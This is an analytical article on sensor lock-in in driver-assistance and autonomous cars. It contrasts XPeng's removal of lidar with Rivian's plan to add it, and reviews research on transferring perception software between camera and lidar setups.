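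According to InsideEVs' *Why Xpeng Is Taking Tesla's Controversial Approach To Autonomy*, XPeng was the first carmaker to put lidar in electric cars, in 2020, though its first such car, the P5 sedan, didn't reach buyers until 2021. XPeng later offered lidar on the G9, P7i, G6 and X9, mostly on the more expensive versions. It then left lidar off the P7+, a large sedan it launched in China on 7 November 2024 (XPENG, 2024).

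Electrek reported that spy photos from February 2024 showed a camouflaged XPeng test car with no lidar, and that XPeng confirmed in July that the P7+ would not have it. So the company tested the design for at least nine months before selling it. SMM's *XPENG P7+ hits market, starting at 186,800 yuan* (about $26,000) lists 11 cameras and three radars, and says the car's driver assistance uses neither lidar nor high-definition maps, even in cities.

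Unlike Tesla's camera-only cars, the P7+ still has radar. XPeng's Liu Xianming told Electrek (2026) that the main driving system uses only cameras, while radar and ultrasonic sensors serve a separate safety system that brakes or steers in an emergency. Liu wants the safety system to be fully independent of the main one. Waymo gives much the same reason for having several kinds of sensor, but XPeng applies it only to emergencies.

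XPeng has stuck to its decision to remove lidar. In August 2025 its head of autonomous driving dismissed reports of a return to lidar as "nonsense" (Burnett, *Xpeng sticks with cameras, rejects LiDAR return reports*). In May 2026 its chief executive, He Xiaopeng, argued that cars no longer need lidar (Gasgoo, *XPENG's He Xiaopeng*). *小鹏机器人IRON不使用激光雷达，采取纯视觉方案* (何 and 焦, 2026) still described XPeng's cars as vision-only on 2 December.

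It is unclear whether XPeng still maintains software that uses the lidar in its older cars. If it has moved those cars to camera software instead, as Tesla did with its radar cars, their owners paid for a sensor that no longer helps the car drive.

### XPeng's reasons

The most concrete reason for removing lidar is speed. According to 何 and 焦, Yuan Tingting, who runs XPeng's robotaxi business, wrote in 2025 that removing lidar simplified the computation and cut the system's response time almost in half. Liu told Electrek that reading out a camera takes a couple of milliseconds, while processing lidar or radar data usually takes tens or hundreds.

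At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 3 metres in a tenth of a second, so a faster response helps in every emergency stop. But if lidar detects a pedestrian half a second before the cameras do, the car gains 15 metres. Which effect matters more depends on how often lidar detects things first, and by how much. XPeng could also avoid the delay and keep lidar by driving with cameras and using lidar only in the separate safety system, where it already uses radar. Faster response is therefore a good reason to keep lidar out of the main driving software, but a weaker reason to remove it from the car.

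XPeng's second reason is about training. "The lidar data can't contribute to the AI system," Candice Yuan, head of product at its autonomous-driving centre, said in September 2025, according to InsideEVs. Taken literally, this isn't true in general. The Cornell group's camera software located cars much better after training on distances measured by lidar. Yuan may have meant only that lidar data doesn't fit easily into large driving models, which is why Waymo's researchers left it out of EMMA.

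Other reasons come from XPeng's humanoid robot, IRON, which also has no lidar. People who know the project told 何 and 焦 that lidar was expensive and that its data kept conflicting with data from other sensors. An employee added that every extra sensor must be aligned with the cameras. A small mounting error hardly matters on a single demonstration robot, but it causes a lot of trouble in mass production. Cars presumably have the same problem, though carmakers have more practice at solving it.

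The project's insiders also conceded that training a robot in simulation with ordinary colour images takes more computing than training it with depth measurements. XPeng can meet this need more easily than most companies because it has 30,000 AI chips for driving research and a separate cluster of more than 10,000 for robots. Its earlier investment makes the camera approach cheaper for XPeng than for a start-up, which is path dependence even if nobody made a mistake.

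No independent comparison of XPeng's cars with and without lidar is available. The company has stayed with cameras for two years while lidar has become cheap, so it evidently doesn't think it has lost much. However, its executives have denied any return to lidar so firmly that going back would be embarrassing. XPeng also sells driver assistance, so a human driver backs up the cameras. With those reservations, its case counts against Musk's claim that lidar users are trapped, because XPeng used lidar and stopped using it by launching a new model.

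### Rivian replaces its first driving system

Rivian scrapped one driving system before it turned to lidar. It designed the first, Gen 1, in 2018 and 2019 and began selling cars with it in 2021. Gen 1 used a front camera from the supplier Mobileye, with software that identified objects and passed them to a long list of hand-written driving rules.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Rivian CEO RJ Scaringe About Building a Car Company*, Scaringe says Rivian realised almost immediately that it had to rethink this approach, because neural networks trained on large amounts of driving data were about to overtake rule-based systems. Rivian started Gen 2 from scratch in early 2021 and launched it in mid-2024. He says the two systems have no hardware in common and "not a single shared line of code". He also says that Gen 1 has "asymptoted", meaning it has stopped improving, and that its data is now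 of no value to Rivian.

Gen 1 comes close to a textbook local maximum. Rivian could have kept adding rules, but the better design required new cameras, a new radar, a new computer and new software all at once, and it took more than three years to build. The problem came from the way Rivian wrote the software, and adding a lidar to Gen 1 would not have fixed that. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, it looks more like bad luck than an avoidable error, since Scaringe says Rivian did not know in 2018 and 2019 that the shift was coming.

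### The plan to add lidar to the R2

Rivian announced on 11 December 2025 that it would add a lidar and its first in-house driving chip, RAP1, to the R2, a new SUV with a planned starting price of $45,000. Levin (2025), in *This Upgrade Could Make The Rivian R2 Fully Autonomous—Eventually*, reports that production of the lidar version was due to start at the end of 2026, several months after the R2 itself.

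In *Rivian Will Add Lidar in 2026, Says Tesla’s Cameras Aren’t Enough* (Feder, 2025), a spokesperson argues that cameras do worse at night and in fog, while lidar can double how far the car sees in the dark. The claim about night is plausible, but fog weakens lidar too. Scaringe's account in the Stratechery interview is more convincing because he relies on radar for fog, heavy rain and snow, and on lidar for distance, up to 900 feet (about 275 metres).

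Vidya Rajagopalan, who leads Rivian's electrical hardware, named lower cost as one of the reasons for adding lidar, according to Fortune (2025). James Philbin, Rivian's head of autonomy, told Levin that a lidar now costs about as much as a forward-facing radar.

The lidar version of Rivian's R2 is arriving later than many people expected. The R2 launched without lidar in June 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Rivian*, reports that the first R2s with lidar will go to Rivian employees before the end of 2026 and to customers some time in 2027. With the employee deliveries, Rivian can say it kept to its date, but as of early December no customer has been able to find out whether lidar makes the car drive better.

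The rest of the system is further along. *Rivian Says Gen 3 Autonomy Hardware Will Cost Less Than Gen 2* (Castillo, 2026) reports that the driving software was already running on RAP1 in September and meeting its performance targets. Rajagopalan said designing the chip in-house let Rivian start on the software almost a year earlier than it could have with a supplier's chip. Volvo, by contrast, had to replace the computer in cars it had already delivered.

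Rivian is also improving its cars that lack lidar. Lambert (2026), in *Rivian limits point-to-point driving to invite-only testers under NDA*, describes a late-2026 trial in which selected owners' Gen 2 and R2 cars can drive them from one address to another under supervision.

### Using lidar cars to teach the others

Rivian expects lidar to help even the cars that don't have it. Scaringe calls the future lidar R2s "ground truth vehicles", meaning cars that record the right answer along with the camera image. Suppose the camera records a blurry, distant shape that could be a car, a person or a reflection off a building. The lidar measures how far away the shape is and whether anything solid is there. From many such examples, the software learns to interpret these shapes from the image alone, and Rivian can put the improved software into cars that have only cameras and radar.

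XPeng's Candice Yuan seemed to say that this could not work. The published experiments support Rivian on this point, as does Tesla's past use of radar to label camera images.

Scaringe also has a competitive motive for adding lidar. Tesla has far more cars collecting data, and he says that with the same sensors, Rivian would need a fleet of millions to catch up. If Rivian sold 50,000 lidar cars and each drove 10,000 miles a year, they would record 500 million miles a year, less than 1 per cent of the roughly 75 billion that Tesla's fleet drives. To keep pace, Rivian would need each mile to be more than 100 times as useful for training its software. That is possible, because most of Tesla's miles are uneventful, but nobody has shown it. Tesla can also put lidar on test cars, and has done so.

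Scaringe expects the best set of sensors to keep changing, and he presents lidar as a cheap way to cover the weaknesses of cameras until cameras become "meaningfully better". If his plan works, the lidar cars will improve the camera software, which will make lidar easier to drop later. Musk's argument that lidar is a crutch implies the opposite, that relying on lidar will leave the camera software weaker and make lidar harder to drop.

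### What Rivian told earlier buyers

A week after the announcement, a Rivian spokesperson told Stumpf (2025), in *Sorry, Early Rivian R2 Buyers*, that the company did not plan any retrofits. Rivian defended launching without lidar as a way to hold down the price and reach more buyers. A support page from October 2026, summarised by Castillo (2026) in *Rivian LiDAR and RAP1*, repeats that there are no plans to retrofit. It adds that neither delaying a delivery nor paying for Autonomy+, Rivian's driving software package, guarantees a buyer the new hardware.

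Tesla sold FSD as a future capability, so it may owe Hardware 3 owners any parts needed to deliver it. Rivian defines Autonomy+ as software for the hardware already in the car, which makes it much harder for its owners to claim new parts.

Rivian hasn't avoided the problem completely. At its December 2025 event, it described "a clear trajectory" for its Gen 2 and future R2 cars that included eyes-off driving and "personal L4", meaning a private car that drives itself with nobody supervising. An owner of a Gen 2 car, which has no lidar, might take that as a promise. But Philbin told reporters that the hardware for L4 would come in the R2s with lidar and the new computer. According to Feder, the lidar cars will eventually get features that the others don't. In May 2026 Philbin said, in Castillo's paraphrase, that he didn't expect a noticeable difference "for some time", which is less reassuring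 for owners who plan to keep their cars for years.

Rivian would still have few cars to retrofit. Levin (2026), in *Rivian Just Had Its Best Quarter Ever*, reports that Rivian aims to deliver 65,000 to 70,000 vehicles in 2026, up from about 42,000 in 2025, and that its finance chief expected the growth to come from the R2. That suggests Rivian will have delivered roughly 25,000 R2s without lidar by the end of the year. If retrofitting each one cost $5,000, the total would be $125 million, a tiny fraction of what Tesla could face. That total will keep rising until the lidar version goes on sale.

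Stumpf pointed out that Rivian also risked losing sales by announcing lidar early, because some buyers might decide to wait for it. Rivian's deliveries still grew from 13,201 vehicles in the third quarter of 2025 to 19,248 in the third quarter of 2026, though it might have sold more without the early announcement.

### How far lidar prices have fallen

Lidar used to cost more than many cars. 电科技网 (2026), a Chinese technology blog, reports that in 2017 a 64-beam lidar from Velodyne, then the standard choice for driverless test cars, cost several hundred thousand yuan. Gasgoo's *Is LiDAR No Longer Necessary in the Automotive Sector?* gives more recent prices for main lidars, the long-range, forward-facing units in driver-assistance cars.

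| Date | Product | Approximate price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Velodyne 64-beam lidar | Tens of thousands of dollars | 电科技网 |
| 2023 | Main lidar for driver assistance | $500 | Gasgoo |
| 2025 | Main lidar for driver assistance | $200 | Gasgoo |
| December 2025 | Some units from Hesai, a Chinese maker | Under $200 | Analyst quoted by Feder |
| First quarter of 2026 | Average for all Hesai products | 1,441 yuan, or $200 | 电科技网 |
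| September 2026 | Lidar for the Rivian R2 | "A few hundred dollars" | Lambert |

These prices are for different products. The Velodyne unit spun on the roof and scanned in every direction, while a main lidar covers only the road ahead. Hesai's average includes short-range sensors that sell for around 700 yuan, so it can fall because customers buy more of those. The figures also leave out wiring, installation and the computing that lidar data needs. But the fall is far too large for these differences to explain. Gasgoo credits most of the recent drop to makers combining more of the lidar's parts on chips.

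### How a falling price creates a local maximum, and then removes it

A company's best design can become a local maximum without the company changing anything. The example is again the carmaker with four possible designs and invented scores, but this time each $100 of lidar lowers a design's score by one point. Before that deduction, a car with lidar and fusion software scores 95. A car with the old camera software scores 70 without lidar and 73 with it, because lidar recordings help train the camera software.

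| Price of a lidar | Cameras, camera software | Lidar, camera software | Cameras, fusion software | Lidar, fusion software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 70 | 23 | 50 | 45 |
| $1,000 | 70 | 63 | 50 | 85 |
| $200 | 70 | 71 | 50 | 93 |

When lidar costs $5,000, cameras with camera software are the best design. Below $2,500, lidar with fusion software is better, but adding lidar without that software still makes the car worse, so the camera company is at a local maximum. Below $300, the company is no longer stuck, because it can add lidar just for the training data, gain a point, and write the fusion software later.

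Rivian's plan resembles the bottom row. From the first day, its R2s with lidar are supposed to collect training data, give drivers a better display and detect distant objects better, with more ambitious features coming later. Volvo's lidars, by contrast, never improved how its cars drove.

The same fall in price can release a company from lock-in. The hypothetical carmaker would have lost $0.3 billion by adding lidar at $500 a car and compensating existing owners. At $200 a car, it would spend about $1.1 billion less over the five years and gain roughly $0.8 billion. This assumes that buyers would still pay $800 extra for the feature, which they might not once it had become cheap and common.

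None of this would persuade XPeng, because its objection is partly about performance. If lidar slows the main system enough to make it drive worse, the 95 in the example should be something like 65. Even a free lidar would then not be worth fitting for fusion, so a lower price settles the question only for companies that already believe lidar helps.

### Lidar in Chinese cars

Most of the fall in lidar's price has happened in China, where it has spread to fairly cheap cars. Gasgoo reports that by 2025 lidar was available on models costing 150,000 yuan, about $21,000, and that it is now reaching cheaper ones, such as the Leapmotor A10. He Xiaopeng was defending cameras as lidar spread among models above 150,000 yuan. These reports cover which models offer lidar and don't measure what share of cars on Chinese roads have it.

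XPeng's camera-only approach is unusual but perhaps not unique. Burnett called XPeng the only major carmaker besides Tesla to attempt it, while InsideEVs wrote that several prominent Chinese companies were using it.

Hesai dominates the supply of lidar, with 55 per cent of China's market for main lidars in March 2026 and, according to an estimate cited by Gasgoo, 43 per cent worldwide. Large volumes lower the cost of each sensor, which attracts more carmakers, much as in Arthur's model. Companies that had no part in starting this process, including Waymo, also benefit. But a carmaker that builds its plans around one dominant supplier has less bargaining power and is exposed if that supplier fails, as Volvo's experience shows.

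#### Whether Chinese rules favour lidar

On 19 June 2026 a Chinese video creator claimed that new national rules would require radar on Level 3 cars and lidar on Level 4 cars from 1 July 2027. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but can ask a person to take over, while a Level 4 car needs no human as long as it stays within the area and conditions it is designed for. XPeng's vice president Yu Tao called the claim fake news.

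He was right about the text. Gasgoo's *L3 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar* (2026) checked the draft standard, GB 44721, and found that it sets levels of performance without naming any type of sensor. The car must detect objects up to 9 metres to either side and far enough ahead for its speed, and it must compensate when conditions make its sensors less reliable. The "redundancy" in the rumour comes from a requirement that the car stay safe if one part of its steering, braking, power or control systems fails.

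A rule can favour one type of sensor even if it doesn't specify which to use. A car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop, plus the distance it travels before it reacts. If the official tests include an unlit pedestrian at that range, where cameras are weakest, companies that use lidar will probably find the tests easier to pass. If the tests mostly involve large vehicles in daylight, XPeng should have no trouble.

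GB 44721 also covers only Levels 3 and 4, so it doesn't apply to the driver assistance that XPeng and most of its rivals sell today. It gives them no immediate reason to add lidar, but it could matter much more to XPeng's robotaxi plans.

### The model change as a way out

XPeng and Rivian both avoided the problem of changing one part at a time. Each waited for a new model or version to change its sensors, and developed the sensors and software together. XPeng started with one new car, so it could judge the result before changing the rest of its range. Rivian paired the lidar with a much more powerful chip and is having employees look for faults first.

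Removing lidar probably took less software work than adding it. XPeng's cars already had cameras, so its engineers mainly had to remove an input and retrain the software to work without it. The nine months between the first spy photos and the launch don't measure that work, because the project must have started before the photos.

Rivian's expensive rebuild was its earlier move from Gen 1 to Gen 2, in which the types of sensor hardly mattered. Its current software feeds the raw signals from every sensor into a single neural network at an early stage. Lidar adds one more signal to that network, so Rivian needs new recordings and new training but should not have to start again. Its lidar test cars have been collecting such recordings since at least the summer of 2026. Adding lidar would be much harder for a company whose software still consisted of hand-written rules.

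Owners of existing cars benefit little from these changes. A P5 keeps a lidar that XPeng no longer wants, while an early R2 will never get the one that Rivian now recommends. Both companies can accept this because their fleets are fairly small and they promised their owners less about lidar than Tesla promised its own.

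## Experiments on moving driving software to different sensors

XPeng and Rivian haven't published how much of their old software and data they could keep when they changed sensors. Switching costs little more than the price of the parts if trained software works nearly as well with the new sensors, but a company that has to start again may be locked in even when the parts are cheap. Researchers can measure how much performance is lost by training software on one sensor suite and testing it on another. Most of them test detectors, the part of the software that finds and locates objects, because they are easy to score.

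### Why trained software fits one set of sensors

A camera's height affects how software estimates distance. Suppose a camera sits 1.6 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A spot on the road 20 metres ahead appears 80 pixels below the horizon. If the camera is only 1.1 metres up, the same spot appears 55 pixels below the horizon, and software that learned distances from the higher camera would place it 29 metres away. Engineers can give the software each camera's exact position, but a network may still learn such shortcuts if all its training images come from one position.

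A different lens causes similar problems. Widening the field of view from 65 to 90 degrees at the same resolution makes objects in the middle of the image about a third smaller, so a car 20 metres away looks the same size as one 31 metres away did through the old lens. Changing the resolution also changes how many pixels an object covers.

Lidars differ in how densely they sample a scene. If 32 beams are spread evenly over 40 degrees, they are about 1.1 metres apart at 50 metres, so one or two hit a pedestrian. With 128 beams, about six do. *GBlobs* (2025) explains that such sampling patterns bias detectors towards the lidar they were trained on. Public datasets also use different lidars. According to *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026), KITTI's has 64 beams and spins 10 times a second, nuScenes' has 32 beams and spins 20 times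 a second, and Waymo combines several lidars on the roof.

Labels also depend on the sensors. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares recordings of the same simulated scenes made with different sets of cameras. The labels were adjusted to what each set could see, which left 179,926 labelled objects with ten cameras and 159,907 with six. If a company adds cameras, its old labels may therefore leave out objects the new cameras can see.

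### Moving the cameras from an SUV to a small car

In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025), Embacher, Holtz and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz tested the effect of camera position in CARLA, a driving simulator. They recorded every scene twice, once with six cameras placed as on an SUV and once with the same cameras placed as on a small car, and changed nothing else. The small car's cameras were 50 centimetres lower and were also closer together, by 90 centimetres from front to back and 20 from side to side. The researchers used 700 scenes for training and 150 for testing.

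Researchers trained six detectors on recordings from an SUV and tested them on a small car. They then used the SUV recordings to generate images from the small car's viewpoint and trained the detectors on those instead. All scores are for the small car and use mean average precision (mAP), as in the nuScenes benchmark.

| Detector | Trained on the small car | Trained on the SUV | Trained on re-rendered SUV recordings |
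|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| Average | 50.3 | 31.8 | 42.5 |

Lowering the cameras by half a metre reduced the detectors' scores by 18.5 points on average, and re-rendering recovered 10.7 of those points. The average error in an object's position rose from 0.60 to 0.94 metres, and re-rendering reduced it to 0.68. Detectors trained on the small car did about as badly on the SUV, so the drop came from adapting too closely to one set of cameras, not simply from the SUV's viewpoint being worse for training.

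Software design made a large difference that the averages don't show. BEVFormer lost 10 points, while StreamPETR lost 35. BEVFormer divides the ground around the car into a fixed grid and uses the known camera positions to look up the pixels for each square, so its grid stays the same when the cameras move. Trained without re-rendered images, it still beat the four detectors of other designs trained with them. Re-rendering raised BEVFormer's score by only 1.3 points, so a company whose software already transfers well may gain little from it.

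These results conflict with a claim in *DVGT* (2025), which attributes poor transfer to the use of explicit geometry to connect images to positions in space. BEVFormer uses explicit geometry this way, and it transferred best. How a detector uses geometry seems to affect transfer more than whether it uses geometry at all.

#### Fourteen sets of cameras

The study by Bader and colleagues, most of whom work at Porsche, covers more kinds of change. They replayed identical scenes in the CARLA simulator with 14 camera setups, on vehicles ranging from a sports car to a fire engine. Three of their four detectors nearly stopped working when the field of view changed in a way that was absent from the training data.

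They also trained one detector on six camera sets at once, using the same total amount of data as for a single set. Despite this variety, its scores on three unfamiliar sets were 38, 71 and 48 per cent lower than those of a detector trained on the set being tested. It did better than the average detector trained on one set, but worse than the best of them.

The detectors in this study were weak even on the cameras they were trained on. The best averaged an mAP of only 16, perhaps because there were just 80 scenes for training and validation. Software trained on millions of miles of driving might lose less accuracy when moved to different cameras, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to what a carmaker would face.

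Bader and colleagues also propose a measure for estimating the difficulty in advance. It pairs each camera in one set with a similar camera in the other and adds up the differences in position, direction and field of view, plus a penalty if the number of cameras differs. For three of the four detectors, it ranked unfamiliar changes fairly well, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A carmaker could calculate the measure from drawings before building the car.

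They conclude that camera position matters most, but their own checks are less clear. For two of the detectors, leaving position out of the measure made almost no difference to its rankings, while leaving out field of view made them much worse.

### Moving from a taxi's lidars to a bus's

The lidar experiment, in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025), used real recordings that the Japanese company TIER IV had collected in Japan with a robotaxi and a bus. The robotaxi had a 128-beam lidar on the roof and several 16-beam lidars around it. The bus had 40-beam lidars and short-range 64-beam lidars at the front, rear and front corners, because a single roof lidar would leave large blind spots around such a boxy vehicle. The dataset had about 21,000 frames from the robotaxi and 13,000 from the bus, labelled under the same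 rules. The researchers measured how well one type of detector worked on the bus data after different kinds of training.

| Training | mAP on the bus |
|---|---|
| Taxi data only | 53.1 |
| Bus data only | 62.0 |
| Taxi data, then 10 per cent of the bus data | 61.8 |
| Taxi data, then all the bus data | 64.6 |
| Both together, then adjustment to the bus | 65.6 |

The taxi detector scored about 9 points lower than one trained on the bus data. But after further training on a tenth of the labelled bus data, at most 1,300 frames, it had almost caught up. The taxi recordings still helped when all the bus data was available, adding as much as 3.6 points.

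This supports, at least for training, Waymo's claim that data from its older hardware greatly reduces the driving it needs for a new generation. TIER IV kept the same type of sensor, as Waymo did, so the experiment doesn't show how much camera data would help a company adding its first lidar.

The gains were also uneven. The version with the best average scored 62.6 on pedestrians, while the taxi detector had scored 65.0 without any bus data. A company that looked only at the average could adopt software that had become worse at detecting pedestrians.

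The problem may be greater when the vehicles differ more. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) tested four detectors on a bicycle after they had been trained on data from cars. They transferred reasonably well for vehicles, but their scores for the worst class of vulnerable road users were 27.5 to 40.6 points lower. Part of that difference may not come from the move, since people are harder to detect than cars with any lidar. The lidar's low position also caused some detectors to misclassify poles and plants as pedestrians.

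### Taking one type of sensor away

Musk's argument depends on how badly a system works when it loses its lidar. In *MambaFusion*, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that uses cameras and lidar, randomly hiding a sensor's data during training to prepare it for such a loss. This is a different detector from the MambaFusion discussed earlier. It kept 85 per cent of its mAP without cameras but only 67 per cent without lidar. At that rate, a detector that scored 73 mAP with both sensors would score about 49 with cameras alone.

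The best recent camera-only detectors score around 61 on nuScenes, so much of such a shortfall would come from the software, not the cameras. This is a real case of fusion software running without lidar, like the one in the invented example with four designs. A company that wants to drop lidar has to build or retrain camera software, but the loss doesn't have to stay that large.

Other fused detectors also depend more on lidar than on cameras. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports an mAP of 67.4 with both sensors and 64.5 with lidar alone. The best camera-only result in its comparison was 35, from a rival system, UniBEV. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), progressively blocking the lidar lowered mAP from 68.5 to 50.1, while blocking the cameras lowered it only to 65.7.

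*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes a more thorough way to prepare for a missing sensor. During training, the system has to reconstruct the hidden sensor's features (the network's internal summary of that sensor's data) from the remaining sensors. A carmaker with lidar on only some of its cars could use this method to run one model on all of them instead of maintaining two.

### Training one model on several vehicles

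Tanaka and colleagues' best result came from a method that a carmaker could use for its whole range:

1. Collect recordings from each type of vehicle and label them under the same rules.
2. Train one model on all of them.
3. Make a copy for each vehicle and train it further on that vehicle's data.
4. Test each copy on its own vehicle, with separate scores for pedestrians and other important classes.

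In the third step, the researchers adjusted only the middle layers of the network, which combine measurements from different places. They didn't change the first layers, which process raw lidar points, or the last ones, which name the objects. This worked slightly better than adjusting all the layers.

The common labelling rules are important. The paper cites an earlier attempt to train one detector on four public datasets, which label different classes of object and come from different countries. Its score on Waymo's data fell from 40.2 to 6.4, and its scores on the other three datasets fell too. A company that buys recordings from others, or changes its own labelling rules, could have the same problem.

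A model can also receive a description of its cameras as an input. *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this with a map that gives the camera's position and the viewing direction for every pixel. The system did well on five public datasets with different cameras, which suggests that one design can work with many sensor suites. The result is weaker evidence that the system would work with a suite that was absent from its training.

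The method in *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* combines points from many lidar scans during training, so that the model depends less on the pattern of any single scan. Accuracy on the original lidar hardly changed, but a rival method that alters the lidar data itself transferred better overall.

### Rendering old recordings from new viewpoints

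Embacher and colleagues recovered their lost accuracy by turning old drives into new training images. NVIDIA describes a similar process in a tutorial for developers. Together, the steps are:

1. Build a three-dimensional model of a recorded drive, with moving cars and people separate from the background.
2. Render it from the original camera positions and compare the result with the real images. If they don't match well, discard the drive.
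3. Put virtual cameras where the new car will have its real ones, and render the drive again.
4. Use a second network to clean up visual errors.
5. Carry over the old labels, correct them for the new view, and train the detector.

Embacher and colleagues took about an hour and a half to build the model for each scene. At that rate, a million scenes would take 1,000 machines about two months. That is expensive, but a large carmaker could afford it and could start the work before the new car exists.

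The method can't recover what the old cameras never recorded. NVIDIA warns that images get worse when the new camera is far from the recorded route or points at an area the old cameras barely covered. Its clean-up network doesn't fix this, and developers still need real data from the new cameras to check the result. NVIDIA reports that the method improved detection in one of its projects, but gives no figures.

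Embacher and colleagues cite earlier research that found lidar makes this kind of reconstruction more accurate. Recording with lidar may therefore make it easier for a company to change its cameras later, so lidar could also reduce lock-in in this way.

### Teaching a camera model from a lidar model

Rivian plans to use its lidar cars to improve the software in its other cars. One way to do this has four steps:

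1. Drive with cameras and lidar, recording both at the same moments.
2. Run a large model on the lidar data, or on both kinds of data, to locate every object. It can be slow, because it doesn't have to drive.
3. Give a second model only the camera images and train it until its answers match the first model's as closely as possible.
4. Install the second model in the cars without lidar.

Engineers call the two models teacher and student. Tesla seems to have made FSD v14 Lite with the same general method, using a large camera model as the teacher. Waymo also uses teachers and students to make its software run efficiently in the car, but doesn't say whether any student works without lidar. The Pseudo-LiDAR experiments provide some evidence for the idea, since camera software improved when it trained on lidar distances.

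A student model can also learn its teacher's mistakes. Tanaka and colleagues had a larger lidar model label the bus recordings and trained the taxi detector on those labels. The detector's mAP fell from 53.1 to 52.0, and its score on pedestrians fell from 65.0 to 58.6. The small number of human labels had worked far better. A teacher is useful only if it works well on the new sensors, so a company may first need some human labels to train it.

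### Generating lidar data from ordinary video

The most ambitious way to reuse recordings is to generate data for sensors that weren't there. *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Waymo, converts video from a single dashcam into the output of eight cameras and a lidar. Training such a system requires dashcam videos paired with Waymo recordings of the same moments. The team had no such pairs, so they built three-dimensional models of about 100,000 ten-second scenes from Waymo's own drives and rendered what a dashcam would have recorded in each. They then trained a generative model to turn the artificial dashcam video back into the real sensor data.

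They tested it on 1,000 short sequences from a camera on a Waymo car's bumper, where they could compare the generated data with the real recordings. The generated lidar points were about 13 per cent closer to the real ones than those of X-Drive, an earlier system they had adapted for the task. For real dashcam videos, 26 people compared three systems' results and ranked the new system's images first 83 per cent of the time and its lidar first 68 per cent.

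A generator can outperform others and still produce data that isn't good enough to train or test a car. The team also ran detection software on real and generated lidar data and found the results comparable, but showed this with pictures rather than scores.

Even with a better generator, lidar data generated from video is still a guess. If a pedestrian in the dark doesn't show up in the dashcam image, the generator has no evidence that lidar would have detected her. Generated data can therefore help adapt software to a new lidar, but it can't do much to train the software for the cases in which lidar is most valuable.

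To try this, a camera-only company would first need real lidar recordings. But 100,000 ten-second scenes come to only about 280 hours of driving. A few dozen test cars could record that in a week, though collecting equally varied scenes would take longer. Tesla's lidar test cars could presumably make these recordings.

#### The Waymo World Model

The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, is a more general system for generating sensor data. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a huge collection of videos to create interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera and lidar data in the form its cars record. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the traffic, or make the simulated car take a different route.

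Waymo has shown generated video clips of a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant on the road, along with lidar views that visitors to its website can explore. It has also converted ordinary videos, from places including Norway and Death Valley, into what its cars' sensors might record there. These examples show that the system can produce convincing scenes, including some that no Waymo car has encountered.

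Waymo says the scenes are realistic and help it prepare for rare events, but The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the company published no benchmark results or independent evaluation. Waymo also hasn't shown that software trained on the scenes drives better, or that the system can imitate a new lidar before Waymo has recorded real data with it, which would be the most useful ability for a company changing its sensors.

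### Wayve's attempt to drive many makers' cars

The London company Wayve sells carmakers driving software that can move between cars, and the carmakers choose their own sensors. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes the system in Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* as a single large network that takes in sensor data and outputs the car's motion. He wants it to drive "many cars with different sensor architectures".

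Carmakers take the idea seriously. *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles* (Musa, 2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz signed a production agreement with Wayve in September 2026, Wayve's third for consumer cars in nine months. Mercedes, Nissan and Stellantis had all joined a $1.2 billion funding round earlier in the year. But the first Mercedes with Wayve's software could be up to two years away, and *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* (Popa, 2026) notes that the software will assist the driver rather than drive the car itself.

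Dickmann, an outside engineer, went from scepticism to "cautious optimism" after one ride in a Wayve Ford Mustang Mach-E test car, which had relatively few sensors (*Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, 2025). A ride in one type of car can't show how well the software moves to another.

Wayve's research is more relevant to the question. Its Rig3R network reconstructs a scene in three dimensions and can use information about the cameras' positions. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve trained it only on Waymo's recordings and tested it on a different set of cameras as well. This is a fair test of whether scene reconstruction transfers to different cameras, but it doesn't test driving.

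Wayve also generates training and test data. It trained its GAIA-2 model on data from cars and vans with various sensors in three countries, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. *GAIA-2* (2025) reports that the model can produce up to five matching camera views for different camera arrangements. Each image has about 0.4 megapixels, compared with 5 for Tesla's newer cameras and 17 for Waymo's main one, so distant objects would lack detail.

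Like Wayve, Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, claims that its software can move to a new vehicle with different sensors. Waabi says each new platform has historically required "very extensive engineering, data collection, retraining, and validation". If these companies succeed, carmakers will be able to buy software that isn't tied to their old sensors, and their own data will give them less reason to keep those sensors. They could become dependent on their software suppliers instead.

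### Retraining is easier to cut than proof of safety

All these methods reduce the work of adapting software to new sensors, but they help less with proving that the car is safe. *Sensor2Sensor*, a paper from a Waymo team, states that general driving models "do not obviate the need for rigorous, per-embodiment evaluation", where an embodiment is a particular vehicle and its sensors. Waymo also includes in its list of lessons that nothing can replace miles driven with no human in control.

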